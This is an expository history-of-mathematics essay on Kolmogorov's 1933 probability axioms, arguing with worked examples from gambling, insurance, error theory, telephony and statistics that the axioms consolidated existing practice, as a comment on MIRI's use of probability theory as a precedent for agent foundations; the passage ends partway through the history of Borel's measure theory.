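# Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability: consolidating an existing practice, and what that means for formal theories of AI agents

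## The 1933 axioms and the claim that they are a precedent

Probability theory is the branch of mathematics that assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to chance events, such as a throw of the dice, a death within the year or the decay of an atom, and gives rules for calculating some of these numbers from others. Its standard foundation is a set of six axioms that the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov stated in 1933 in a 62-page German monograph, *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Foundations of the Theory of Probability). The axioms make probability a special case of measure, the mathematical notion of size that also covers length, area and volume. Most research and advanced teaching in the subject since the Second World War has started from these axioms.

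The 1933 book is also used as a historical precedent for agent foundations, a research programme that seeks mathematical theories of reasoning and goal-directed systems as groundwork for making advanced AI safe. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), posted on the forum LessWrong in July under the name So8res, Nate Soares explained how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pursues this programme, chooses its problems. He called the development of probability theory "a particularly good analogy" for the institute's work. In his account, people who tried to formalise uncertainty reasoned themselves into paradoxes for hundreds of years, until a concerted effort by Kolmogorov and others succeeded and useful tools followed. MIRI hoped to do something similar for several subjects, including logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about a claim, such as an unproved theorem,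 when what one knows already settles whether it is true but one has not worked out the answer.

Maurice Fréchet, a French mathematician who had worked on both measure and probability, described Kolmogorov's achievement differently at a colloquium in Geneva in 1937. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) quotes the written version of his address. According to Fréchet, "all the elements needed to formulate explicitly the whole body of axioms" had come together in 1909, when Émile Borel extended the addition rule for probabilities to infinite sequences of events. In Fréchet's view, Kolmogorov checked that these elements were enough, brought them together and took responsibility for saying that the theory needed nothing further. Fréchet did not believe Kolmogorov wanted to claim anything more for the axioms.

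Fréchet had some reason to play down the 1933 book. He presented axioms of his own to students in Paris in 1929–30 and returned to them in his 1937 treatise, keeping his distance from everyone else's (Cléry, 2025, *Du rôle de l'enseignement dans la recherche d'un universitaire mathématicien*). The zbMATH Open (2026) review of Cléry's article notes that he also rejected any simple identification of probability with measure. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) reports that he rewrote the Geneva text after the colloquium, but he was at least consistent, since he had already told a congress in Oslo in 1936 that the elements of Kolmogorov's exposition were scattered through other authors' publications.

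The better support for his verdict comes from Kolmogorov's preface to the book, which appeared in English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950). Kolmogorov wrote there that this view of probability had been current for some time among certain mathematicians and lacked only a complete exposition. The speed of the writing is consistent with this. In *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Vovk (2026) uses Kolmogorov's letters to date the start of work to 26 October 1932, and Kolmogorov dated the preface Easter 1933. He planned to base the first chapter closely on lecture notes he had already prepared for students in Dnipro.

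Soares accepted that Kolmogorov had existing methods to formalise, which he called "intuitive but not-yet-well-understood". The disagreement is over what state those methods were in before 1933, and accounts of Kolmogorov's book often support both views. Datta (2026), in *The Man Who Tamed Uncertainty*, credits Kolmogorov with turning "a collection of informal methods" into a rigorous theory, but adds that the right pieces were already available. If probability was a muddle before 1933, the axioms are an example of theory rescuing a subject that needed it. If it was a working subject, Kolmogorov could check his axioms against a large supply of accepted answers, which a theorist of future AI systems may lack.

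### The six axioms

Kolmogorov began with a set E, the outcome space, whose elements are the possible outcomes of an experiment. He called these outcomes elementary events. An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome is one of its elements. Ordinary phrases about events then correspond to operations on sets. "A or B" is the union A ∪ B, "both A and B" is the intersection A ∩ B, and two events exclude each other when they have no outcome in common. The empty set ∅ is the impossible event. F is the collection of sets that count as events, and P is the function that assigns each event a probability.

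| Axiom | In symbols | In ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| I | If A and B are in F, so are A ∪ B, A ∩ B and A − B | If A and B are events, so are "A or B", "both A and B" and "A but not B" |
| II | E is in F | "Some outcome or other occurs" is an event |
| III | P(A) ≥ 0 for every A in F | Every event has a probability, and it is never negative |
| IV | P(E) = 1 | It is certain that some outcome occurs |
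| V | If A ∩ B = ∅, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) | When two events exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities |
| VI | If A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … and no outcome lies in every Aₙ, then P(Aₙ) → 0 | If events shrink until nothing is left, their probabilities shrink to zero |

The numbering follows the German original. The Russian editions merge Axioms I and II, as Vovk notes, and modern introductions often count only three axioms. Datta, for instance, lists non-negativity, a total probability of 1 and additivity, and mentions in a footnote that additivity must cover infinite sequences. Such a list puts the conditions on F in the definition of an event and combines Axiom VI with Axiom V. Kolmogorov introduced Axiom VI separately, in his second chapter. Axioms I to V suffice for any problem with finitely many events.

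### Two dice

If we throw a red die and a blue die, each outcome is a pair of numbers, red first, so E has 36 elements, from (1, 1) to (6, 6). If we count every subset of E as an event, there are 2³⁶ events, about 69 billion. Axioms I and II then hold automatically, because combining subsets of E always produces a subset of E.

Kolmogorov constructs the probabilities by giving each outcome a non-negative number, with the numbers adding up to 1, and adding up the numbers for the outcomes in an event to get its probability. For two fair dice, each outcome gets 1/36. No event then has a negative probability, and E has probability 36/36 = 1, so Axioms III and IV hold.

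For Axiom V, let A be the event that the total is seven. It has six outcomes, (1, 6), (2, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 2) and (6, 1), so P(A) = 6/36. Let B be the event that the total is eleven. It has two outcomes, (5, 6) and (6, 5), so P(B) = 2/36. The total cannot be both seven and eleven, so the probability that it is one or the other is 6/36 + 2/36 = 8/36. The probabilities of overlapping events cannot simply be added. If C is the event that the red die shows six, P(C) is also 6/36, but (6, 1) belongs to both A and C, so their union has 11 outcomes and a probability of 11/36 rather than 12/36.

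When there are only finitely many events, Axiom VI follows from the other axioms. A decreasing sequence of events can then shrink only finitely many times, so if no outcome belongs to all of them, the events are empty from some point on. The empty set has probability 0 by Axioms IV and V.

The multiplication rule needs only a definition, not a further axiom. Kolmogorov defined the conditional probability of one event given another as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. Once the red die has shown six, the probability of a total of seven is 1/36 divided by 6/36, or 1/6, which is also the chance that the blue die shows one. Multiplying out the definition gives the old rule for the probability that two events both happen. Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis after an observation, follows within a page. Mathematicians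 had been deriving the addition and multiplication rules since the eighteenth century by counting equally likely cases, and both rules remained unchanged in the new system.

The axioms do not supply starting probabilities such as 1/36. A gambler has to get these from the symmetry of the dice or from a record of throws, and the axioms govern only what follows from them. If the dice are loaded so that a double six comes up half the time and each of the other 35 pairs has a probability of 1/70, all six axioms still hold, and the probability of seven or eleven is now 8/70. Kolmogorov called his system incomplete because different problems call for different probabilities.

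F can also be smaller than the set of all subsets. A player who is told only the total of the two dice can distinguish 11 totals, and therefore 2¹¹, or 2,048, events. Together, these events satisfy Axioms I and II. "The red die shows six" is not one of them, so it has no probability in this smaller model.

A random variable is a number that depends on the outcome. Formally, it is a function on E such that, for every number *a*, the set of outcomes where the function is less than *a* is an event. The total of the two dice is a random variable for both players. The number on the red die is a random variable for the player who sees the dice, but not for the player who hears only totals, because "the red die shows less than six" is not among that player's 2,048 events. The expected value of a random variable is the average of its values, weighted by their probabilities. For the total of two fair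 dice, it is 2 × 1/36 + 3 × 2/36 + … + 12 × 1/36 = 252/36 = 7.

### Infinitely many events

Axiom VI begins to matter when the experiment has no fixed end. Suppose we throw the two fair dice until a double six appears, and the outcome is the number of throws. Let Aₙ be the event that it takes more than n throws. Each event contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, because no whole number is larger than every n. The probability of Aₙ is (35/36)ⁿ, which is about 0.06 for n = 100 and less than one in a million for n = 500. It tends to zero as n grows, as Axiom VI requires.

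Vovk describes a model that satisfies Axioms I to V but violates Axiom VI. In a sequence of trials, an event has probability zero on each trial, yet with probability 1 it happens at some trial. For any number of trials fixed in advance, the probability is 1 that the wait for the event is longer.

Given the other five, Axiom VI is equivalent to countable additivity, the addition rule for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. Kolmogorov's proof is short. Suppose that A is the union of the mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and let Rₙ be the part of A that remains after one removes the first n of them. By Axiom V,

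P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ).

The remainders shrink to nothing, so by Axiom VI their probabilities tend to zero, and P(A) equals the sum of the infinite series. Conversely, countable additivity implies Axiom VI. If B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on shrink to nothing, then B₁ splits into the layers B₁ − B₂, B₂ − B₃ and so on, whose probabilities add up to P(B₁) by countable additivity. P(Bₙ) is the sum of the terms after the first n − 1, which tends to zero because the series converges.

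Kolmogorov supported Axiom V, which says that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, with an argument from frequencies. If a total of seven comes up m₁ times in n throws and eleven comes up m₂ times, one or the other comes up m₁ + m₂ times, so the frequencies add. He had no such argument for Axiom VI, because no one observes infinitely many events. He wrote that restricting the theory to models that satisfy Axiom VI was arbitrary, but that many kinds of researchers had found it expedient.

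Infinite sequences also require a larger collection of events. Suppose an outcome is now an endless record of throws, and the events are at first only those that some fixed number of throws decides. These events satisfy Axioms I and II. They do not include "a double six comes up sooner or later", since no fixed number of throws can rule it out. That event is the union of "the first double six comes at throw 1", "the first double six comes at throw 2" and so on. A sigma-field, which Kolmogorov called a Borel field, is a collection of events closed under complements and under unions of countably many events, meaning as many as can be arranged in a sequence. A sigma-field that contains the original events therefore contains this one too. Kolmogorov wrote that only such collections give "full freedom of action". He also proved that a model satisfying all six axioms can always be extended to a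 sigma-field, and that the probabilities of the original events determine those of the new ones in the smallest such extension.

On a sigma-field, P is a measure in the full sense, a function that gives each set a size so that the size of a union of disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of sets. Length is a familiar example. If a number between 0 and 1 is picked so that intervals of equal length are equally likely to contain it, the probability that it falls between 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.3, the length of that interval. A probability differs from other measures only in that the whole space has size 1. An expected value is then an integral, the continuous counterpart of the weighted average for the dice. Kolmogorov credited these ideas to earlier work, writing in the preface that the analogies between measure and probability, and between integral and expected value,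 became apparent after Henri Lebesgue published his theories of measure and integration, and that Fréchet had made both notions independent of geometry.

### Consolidation and theory-first success

A practice is a body of calculations and methods that people use on real problems, with agreed ways of telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a dice player may reason that two dice have 11 possible totals, so a total of seven has a probability of 1/11. Anyone can show that this is wrong by counting the 36 possible pairs or by throwing the dice often enough.

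A consolidation is a theory that puts results and methods already in use on one explicit basis. Kolmogorov took a theory of this kind as his model. He wanted probability to develop from axioms "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra", and he referred his readers to David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, a subject with two thousand years of accepted theorems behind it. Axioms in Hilbert's tradition put an existing science in order. Corry, in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, traces the axiomatic method to Hilbert's concern with the foundations of empirical science in general, and notes that Hilbert counted geometry itself among the sciences with strong empirical content.

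A theory-first success is a theory that someone worked out before the practice it describes existed, and that people later found useful. One candidate in MIRI's essay is Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation, which "proved quite useful once computers were developed".

Four questions help to tell which of the two a given case is, and how much the theory achieved:

1. Was there a stock of agreed results before the theory?
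2. Was the mathematics that the theory needed already available?
3. Did the theory reproduce the old results before it added new ones?
4. Did practice change because of it?

A stock of agreed results requires only that competent people can reach the same answers on a wide range of problems, even if they disagree about what the answers mean or run into paradoxes in unusual cases. Such results constrain a theorist. If Kolmogorov's axioms had given anything other than 8/36 for the probability of rolling a total of seven or eleven with two fair dice, mathematicians would have rejected the axioms and kept the figure. A theorist who works ahead of practice has few such results to check a theory against, and may also have to invent the mathematics.

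A new foundation can be valuable without changing everyday calculation, because it can make new research possible or let people in different fields share their results. But an example of this would be weak evidence for the stronger claim that practitioners needed the foundation to do reliable work.

A book can also consolidate existing practice in some chapters and open new ground in others. Kolmogorov named three topics in the 1933 book that went beyond what specialists already knew: probabilities on spaces of infinitely many dimensions, a point of calculus about expected values, and above all a general theory of conditional probability. He added that these had arisen "of necessity, from some perfectly concrete physical problems", so even here some practice came before the theory.

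Historians and reviewers disagree about how original this new material was. Shafer and Vovk call the book "a synthesis and a manual", find its real originality in its rhetoric and philosophy, and credit earlier authors with most of the mathematics, even in the novel chapters. Gouvêa (2018), reviewing *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* for the Mathematical Association of America, thinks the modest preface probably understates the book's originality. He bases this on what Kolmogorov built beyond the basic observation that a probability is a measure and an expected value is an integral, so his argument does not contradict Fréchet's verdict on the six axioms.

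## What gamblers, insurers, statisticians and physicists could calculate before 1933

By 1933 people had been calculating probabilities, and settling disputes about the answers, for nearly 280 years. The methods began with gambling and spread to insurance, astronomy, physics, engineering and statistics. Kolmogorov's axioms had to reproduce the many results that people in these fields already agreed on.

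### The problem of points

The problem of points is how to divide the stakes when two players who have bet on a match must stop before either has won. Utah State University's *The Problem of Points* traces it to a book that Luca Pacioli published in 1494, and notes that Gerolamo Cardano later attempted it. In 1654 the Chevalier de Méré put it to Blaise Pascal, who discussed it by letter with Pierre de Fermat. Pascal and Fermat solved it by different methods in these letters, translated as *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (2009).

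In Pascal's example, each player stakes 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the first to win three games takes all 64. Suppose they stop when the first player has won two games and the second has won one. If they played once more, the first player would either win and take 64, or lose and make the score two all, which would entitle each player to 32. The first player is therefore sure of 32 either way. Each player has an even chance of winning the other 32, so they should split them equally, which gives the first player 48 and the second 16.

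Pascal then worked backwards. At two games to none, the next game leads either to 64 pistoles or to the position just solved, worth 48, so the first player's share is halfway between, 56. At one game to none, it is halfway between 56 and 32, which is 44.

Fermat counted combinations instead. When the score is two games to one, two more games are enough to settle the match. Those two games can go four ways, and the first player wins the match in three of them, so he should get three quarters of the 64, which is again 48. The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that this count includes games nobody would play, since the match ends if the first player wins the next game. Pascal replied that the players could agree to play on without gain or loss to either, because the extra games cannot change who has won.

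Pascal himself misapplied Fermat's method to a game with three players. Suppose the first player needs one more win and the other two need two each. Three more games are enough to settle the match, and they can turn out in 27 ways. In some of these, the first player wins one game and the third player wins the next two. Pascal thought that under Fermat's method both had reached their targets and should share the stake, which gave the three players shares of 16, 5½ and 5½ out of 27. His own step-by-step method gave 17, 5 and 5, so he suspected that Fermat's method failed for more than two players.

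Fermat had sent the figures 17, 5 and 5 before this objection reached him. He answered that the first player's win ends the match, whatever happens afterwards, and he checked the figures in two ways. With four further games instead of three, there are 81 sequences, which divide 51, 15 and 15, in the same proportion. If play stops once the match is decided, the first player wins at the first, second or third game with chances 1/3, 2/9 and 2/27, which add up to 17/27. Pascal wrote in October that he was perfectly satisfied.

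The problem had been in print for 160 years, which gives some support to Soares's picture of people who reasoned themselves into paradoxes. But Pascal and Fermat cleared up the confusion in a few months of letters, 279 years before the axioms. They had independent methods that should have given the same answer, so when their answers differed, one of them had made a mistake that the other could find.

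### The classical definition and its two rules

Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham De Moivre in 1718 turned such reasoning into a general definition of an event's probability as the number of equally likely cases that favour it divided by the total number of such cases. In the 1756 edition of his gambling manual, *The Doctrine of Chances*, De Moivre gives the example of an event with three chances to happen and two to fail. Its probability is 3/5, so someone who will receive £100 if it happens has an expectation worth £60.

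De Moivre derived both of the classical rules from this definition, and Shafer and Vovk set out the argument in modern form. Let there be N equally likely cases, of which *a* favour event A and *b* favour event B. If A and B cannot both happen, no case appears in both lists, so *a* + *b* cases favour one or the other. The probability of "A or B" is

(*a* + *b*)/N = *a*/N + *b*/N,

which is the addition rule. For the multiplication rule, let A and B be any two events, and suppose that *c* of the *a* cases favouring A also favour B. The probability that both happen is

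*c*/N = *a*/N × *c*/*a*.

The first factor is the probability of A. The second is the probability of B once A has happened, because *a* cases then remain and B occurs in *c* of them.

For example, there are 52 × 51 = 2,652 ordered ways to draw two cards from a full pack. The first card is an ace in 204 of them, and both are aces in 12. The multiplication rule gives the chance of drawing two aces in a row as 204/2,652 × 12/204 = 1/13 × 1/17 = 1/221, which matches the direct count of 12/2,652.

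These rules explained why people lost money on bets that had seemed sound. De Méré knew that betting on a six within four throws of one die was profitable, but betting on a double six within 24 throws of two dice was not. He expected the bets to be equally good because 4 throws for 6 outcomes is the same ratio as 24 throws for 36, so he concluded that arithmetic contradicted itself. By the multiplication rule, the chance of missing every time is (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48, in the first bet and (35/36)²⁴, or about 0.51, in the second. There is no contradiction, because keeping the ratio of throws to outcomes the same does not keep the chance of missing the same.

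De Moivre describes a more expensive mistake in a game called the Royal Oak. A ball could land on any of 32 points, but a winning player got back 28 stakes instead of 32, so players lost an average of one eighth of the money they staked. When players complained, the master of the game bet that any point they named would come up within 22 throws. The players took this as proof that the odds favoured them and went on losing, though the bet had no bearing on whether 28 stakes was a fair payout. The bet itself slightly favoured the master, because the chance of a point failing to come up in 22 throws is (31/32)²², just under one half.

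In the nineteenth century, mathematicians extended the definition to continuous quantities by comparing lengths, areas or volumes instead of counting cases. According to Shafer and Vovk, the derivations of the two rules were still standard in the leading textbooks of Henri Poincaré (1896), Andrei Markov (1900) and Emanuel Czuber (1903).

### Life annuities and insurance

A life annuity pays its owner a fixed sum every year until a named person dies. In 1671 Jan de Witt, the leading minister of Holland, worked out how its price should vary with that person's age. The astronomer Edmond Halley did so for England in 1693, using registers of births and deaths from Breslau. Halley's rule, which *The Valuation of Life Annuities* quotes, is to multiply the present value of each future year's payment by the fraction of people of the given age whom the life table shows as still alive in that year,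 and then add up the results. The people in the table take the place of equally likely cases.

Halley found that, at 6 per cent interest, an annuity was worth 13.44 times its yearly payment for a child of ten, 9.21 times for a person of fifty and 5.32 times for a person of seventy. The English government was then charging seven times the yearly payment at every age, so anyone who bought an annuity on the life of a healthy ten-year-old paid about half of what it was worth.

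According to Bellhouse, in *Eighteenth Century English Life Annuities*, Halley's work had little impact until De Moivre published his own in 1725. De Moivre assumed that the number of survivors falls by the same amount every year, which reduces Halley's sum to a single formula. For a person of fifty at 6 per cent interest, the formula values a life annuity at 9.49 times the yearly payment, compared with Halley's 9.21. The method came into daily commercial use.

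Mispricing annuities could cost a government a great deal. In 1808 Parliament let holders of perpetual government bonds exchange them for life annuities, with prices based on a table of deaths in the town of Northampton. Rothschild (2007), in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets*, shows that the people named in these contracts lived much longer than the table predicted. John Finlaison, whom Parliament commissioned in 1823 to investigate, put the public loss at about £95,000 a year, Lord Althorp told the Commons (Hansard, 25 March 1828). Another member, Monck, pointed out that the same table had made money for the Equitable insurance office, which paid out when people died, because it overstated deaths. The government lost money because it had to pay annuities until people died.

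Finlaison built new tables from the recorded deaths of the annuitants, with separate figures for men and women, and sales resumed. The new prices were still too low for some of the annuities sold. The rules let anyone buy an annuity on a stranger's life, and *Financial History* (2025) reports that speculators sought out old people in excellent shape who lived in healthy parts of the country. Rothschild finds that later annuitants outlived even Finlaison's tables.

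All of these errors were in the figures for how long people would live, and counting deaths exposed them. Nobody had to revise the addition or multiplication rule. Kolmogorov's axioms leave the starting probabilities to the user, so either table would have been consistent with them.

Insurers also needed to know how much a whole company might have to pay. In his doctoral thesis of 1903, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg modelled total claims as a process in which claims arrive at random moments, each for a random amount. By 1926 he was studying the probability that a company will be ruined if premiums come in steadily and payments go out in jumps. According to Englund and Martin-Löf, in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, nobody had previously defined the kind of process he used, and many scholars tried to follow his highly individual notation but nearly all gave up. Lundberg could do the mathematics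 without a general theory of random processes, but he had no common language for explaining it to others. Harald Cramér later turned the work into a coherent theory, beginning with a monograph in 1930.

### Errors of measurement

An astronomer who measures the same angle several times gets different answers. The theory of errors gives methods for combining them and for estimating how far to trust the result. Sheynin, in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2017), calls it a most important chapter of probability theory from the mid-eighteenth century until the 1920s.

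Its main method was least squares, which Carl Friedrich Gauss presented with a probabilistic justification in 1809. One chooses the value that minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies. For readings of 10, 12, 13 and 17, that value is their average, 13. The discrepancies are 3, 1, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 26, whereas a value of 12 would give 30. With one unknown, the method only returns the average, but astronomers could also use it to find several unknowns together, such as the quantities that fix a planet's orbit.

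Gauss assumed that the average of repeated measurements is the most probable value of the quantity measured, and argued that errors must then follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the normal law. Given that law, least squares yields the most probable values in more complicated problems too. In the 1820s he gave a second argument for least squares that did not need the normal law.

In 1818 the astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel provided a separate check by working through measurements that James Bradley had made at Greenwich between 1750 and 1762. The errors followed the normal law, according to the list of Bessel's works in *Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel*. Gauss's 1816 paper, translated as *Gauss on Precision of Observations*, shows how to calculate how uncertain an estimate of measurement precision is. It gives limits that have an even chance of containing the true precision. The limits narrow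 with the square root of the number of observations, and for 100 observations they are about 5 per cent either side of the estimate.

### Gases and telephone calls

Statistical mechanics explains heat and the behaviour of gases by the motion of huge numbers of molecules. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann used it to explain why some processes never run backwards. For example, a gas released into a box fills it and does not gather again in one half. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. An ordinary box of gas contains far more than 100 molecules. Boltzmann's explanation requires assuming which arrangements are equally likely and treating a vanishingly small probability as an impossibility.

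Experiments could show that such an assumption, or the physics behind it, was wrong. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell calculated how much more heat air should need to warm by a given amount at constant pressure than at constant volume. His model of colliding, spinning molecules gave a ratio of 1.333, but measurements gave 1.408. Maxwell concluded that molecules could not be the kind of bodies he had supposed, and he had no reason to doubt the probability calculus.

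Telephone engineers had to decide how many lines an exchange needed, since too few would turn callers away and too many would waste money. Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published a formula in 1917 for the proportion of calls lost. MacTutor's *Agner Krarup Erlang* reports that companies in many countries soon used it, including the British Post Office.

Let *a* be the average number of new calls that arrive during the length of one average call, and let there be N lines. Erlang considered an exchange in statistical equilibrium, where the number of busy lines rises from *j* to *j* + 1 as often as it falls back. It rises when a call arrives and falls when any one of the *j* + 1 calls ends. For the two to balance, the probability of *j* + 1 busy lines must be *a*/(*j* + 1) times the probability of *j*. Starting from an idle exchange, this gives probabilities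 in the proportions 1, *a*, *a*²/2!, *a*³/3! and so on, where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The exchange loses a call when all N lines are busy, which has probability

(*a*ᴺ/N!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ/N!).

If *a* is 2 and there are three lines, the terms are 1, 2, 2 and 4/3, and the exchange loses 4/19 of its calls, or about 21 per cent. With five lines it loses under 4 per cent.

According to *Erlang Model for Multi-type Data Flow* (2024), the formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at random, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short calls are the most common. The formula still holds if the lengths follow another distribution, because call lengths affect the proportion of lost calls only through their average, as *Sharing within limits* (2018) notes. An exchange could check the prediction by counting the callers it turned away. American engineers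 regarded the mathematics as settled enough to borrow. *The Theory of Probabilities Applied to Telephone Trunking Problems* (1922), a Bell System paper, proposes to handle simple cases by "well-known probability methods".

### Statistical tests and the British statisticians

A statistical test checks whether data fit a hypothesis too badly for chance to be a reasonable explanation. In 1900 Karl Pearson, a statistician in London, introduced the chi-squared test. Suppose the six faces of a die come up 16, 5, 9, 7, 6 and 17 times in 60 throws. A fair die would average 10 each. Pearson's method is to square each difference, divide it by the expected 10 and add up the results, which gives 13.6. A fair die produces a total at least this large in only about 2 per cent of such experiments, which is reason to suspect that this die is unfair.

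Pearson's method needed large samples. William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and published as "Student", dealt with small ones in 1908. He worked out how far the average of a few measurements is likely to stray from the true average when one must also estimate the spread from those measurements. His derivation had gaps. To test his conclusion, he wrote the measurements of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffled them, dealt them into 750 samples of four, and compared the results with his curve.

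Ronald Fisher supplied rigorous proofs for Student's result and corrected an error of Pearson's. Pearson judged the chi-squared value of a table with two rows and two columns as if three of the four entries could vary freely. Fisher argued in 1922 that only one can, because the row and column totals fix the rest. At the customary 5 per cent level, Fisher's threshold is 3.84 and Pearson's is 7.81, so a value of 5 counts against the hypothesis only by Fisher's reckoning. Udny Yule generated tables by random trials in the same year, and their values agreed with Fisher's reckoning. Pearson never conceded, but others could rely on Fisher's proof and Yule's experiment.

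Statisticians using these tests still had no general reason to prefer one measure of misfit to another. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, gave one in February 1933, shortly before the date on Kolmogorov's preface. They fixed how often a test may reject a hypothesis when it is true, then looked for the test most likely to reject it when a specified alternative is true instead. They proved that the best test rejects the hypothesis when the data are sufficiently more probable under the alternative than under the hypothesis.

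The British led this field but took little interest in the mathematical theory of probability. Shafer and Vovk report that British statisticians found the classical theory too dependent on assumptions made in advance of experience, and preferred to reason directly about frequencies. The most theoretical works Karl Pearson recommended to his students were three nineteenth-century books by Augustus De Morgan, William Whitworth and Harald Westergaard. The British did develop statistical theory. Sheynin credits Fisher with creating the theory of mathematical statistics, where Pearson had left an applied discipline, and adds that two of its principles, maximum likelihood and minimal variance, came from the theory of errors. Still, the British case is strong evidence that people could build reliable and original methods without an agreed foundation for probability, since these statisticians hardly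 used even the classical one.

### The paradox of the three boxes

Practitioners also met paradoxes, the best known of which came from an 1889 textbook by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. It involves three identical jewellery boxes, each with two drawers. Box A has a gold medal in each drawer, Box B has a silver medal in each, and Box C has one of each. Someone picks a box at random, so the probability that it is Box C is 1/3.

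Now the person opens one drawer at random and finds a gold medal. The box must be A or C, which seems to make the probability of C one half. If the medal is silver, the box must be B or C, and the same reasoning gives one half. The probability would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the drawer contained, so merely opening a drawer would change it.

Bertrand did not accept this conclusion, and Poincaré explained what was wrong with it. Call the drawers of each box α and β, and let the gold medal in Box C be in drawer α. There are six equally likely cases for the drawer that the person opens:

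| Drawer opened | Medal found |
|---|---|
| Box A, drawer α | Gold |
| Box A, drawer β | Gold |
| Box B, drawer α | Silver |
| Box B, drawer β | Silver |
| Box C, drawer α | Gold |
| Box C, drawer β | Silver |

Drawing a gold medal leaves three equally likely cases, two from Box A and one from Box C, so the probability of Box C is still 1/3. The faulty argument treats the two remaining boxes as equally likely, even though there are twice as many ways to draw gold from Box A. This is the same kind of mistake as giving each of the 11 possible totals of two dice a probability of 1/11.

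Poincaré needed only the classical definition and a careful list of cases. Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability gives the same answer, since the probability of choosing Box C and finding gold is 1/6, the probability of finding gold at all is 1/2, and 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3. Shafer and Vovk count the confusion caused by Bertrand's paradoxes among the reasons for dissatisfaction with the classical theory. In this case, though, the confusion was about how to apply the theory, and the theory could clear it up.

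### Where agreement ran out

Critics called the classical definition circular because it defines probability in terms of "equally likely cases", and "equally likely" already means equally probable. The definition also fits many applications badly. There is no obvious list of equally likely cases for a loaded die, or for whether a man of fifty will reach sixty. Actuaries could use observed frequencies, but the definition did not justify applying the classical rules to them.

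Writers disagreed about how to repair the definition, though they would all have given the same odds for a pair of dice. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries argued in 1886 that objective probabilities exist only where one can trace equally likely cases back to the physical circumstances that produce them. According to Shafer and Vovk, his principle did not last because no one knew how to use it. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard regarded perfect equality between cases as a mathematical assumption that nobody can verify. Two American textbooks of the 1920s, one of them by Thornton Fry of Bell Telephone Laboratories, dropped equally likely cases and derived the rules from long-run frequencies.

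With continuous quantities, the disagreement could extend to the answers. Another of Bertrand's problems is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. If one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3, because the second end must fall on the third of the circumference opposite the first. If one picks the chord's distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, because that distance must be less than half the radius. Both calculations are correct for their procedures, but the term "random chord" does not specify which procedure to use. A related puzzle of Bertrand's, about great circles on a sphere, required new mathematics.

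The classical theory also had little to offer on some questions that involve infinitely many possibilities. Physicists had formulas for Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, but the classical definition could not assign probabilities to the whole path of a particle. The same difficulty arose even in coin tossing. By Bernoulli's theorem of 1713, the proportion of heads in a long enough series of tosses will very probably be close to one half. The theorem concerns a finite number of tosses, so one can prove it by counting cases. But no finite list of equally likely cases can show whether the proportion settles down to one half in an endless series.

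## How countable additivity entered probability

The classical rules are for adding the probabilities of finitely many events. Kolmogorov's sixth axiom extends this addition to infinite sequences of events. Émile Borel brought the extension into pure mathematics in the 1890s while working on infinite series, and it entered probability in 1909 through a theorem about an infinite sequence of coin tosses.

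### Borel, Lebesgue and Fréchet on measure

Before Borel, Giuseppe Peano and Camille Jordan measured a set of points on a line by approximating it from inside and outside with finitely many intervals. Their method fails for the fractions between 0 and 1 because the two approximations give different lengths. The fractions are dense, meaning that every interval between 0 and 1 contains some of them, so finitely many intervals that cover them all must have a total length of at least 1. But every interval also contains irrational numbers, so none fits inside the set, and the inside approximation has length 0.

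Borel allowed infinitely many intervals. One can list the fractions in a sequence, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. If an interval of length 1/20 covers the first fraction, and each later fraction gets an interval half as long as the one before, the total length is 1/10. Starting with a shorter interval makes the total as small as one likes.

In his doctoral thesis of 1894, Borel found such a covering for the points on a curve at which certain infinite series diverge. The points were dense, and Shafer and Vovk report that mathematicians had thought they prevented the function from being extended across the curve. Borel used the covering to show that the series converged almost everywhere on the curve, so the function could be extended.

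This way of measuring would be useless if the same method could cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Borel proved that it cannot. If infinitely many open intervals cover a closed interval, some finite number of them already do, and their total length must exceed that of the interval they cover. Barone and Novikoff (1978), in *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*, regard this result, now called the Heine–Borel theorem, as central to the theory of measure that Borel published in 1898.

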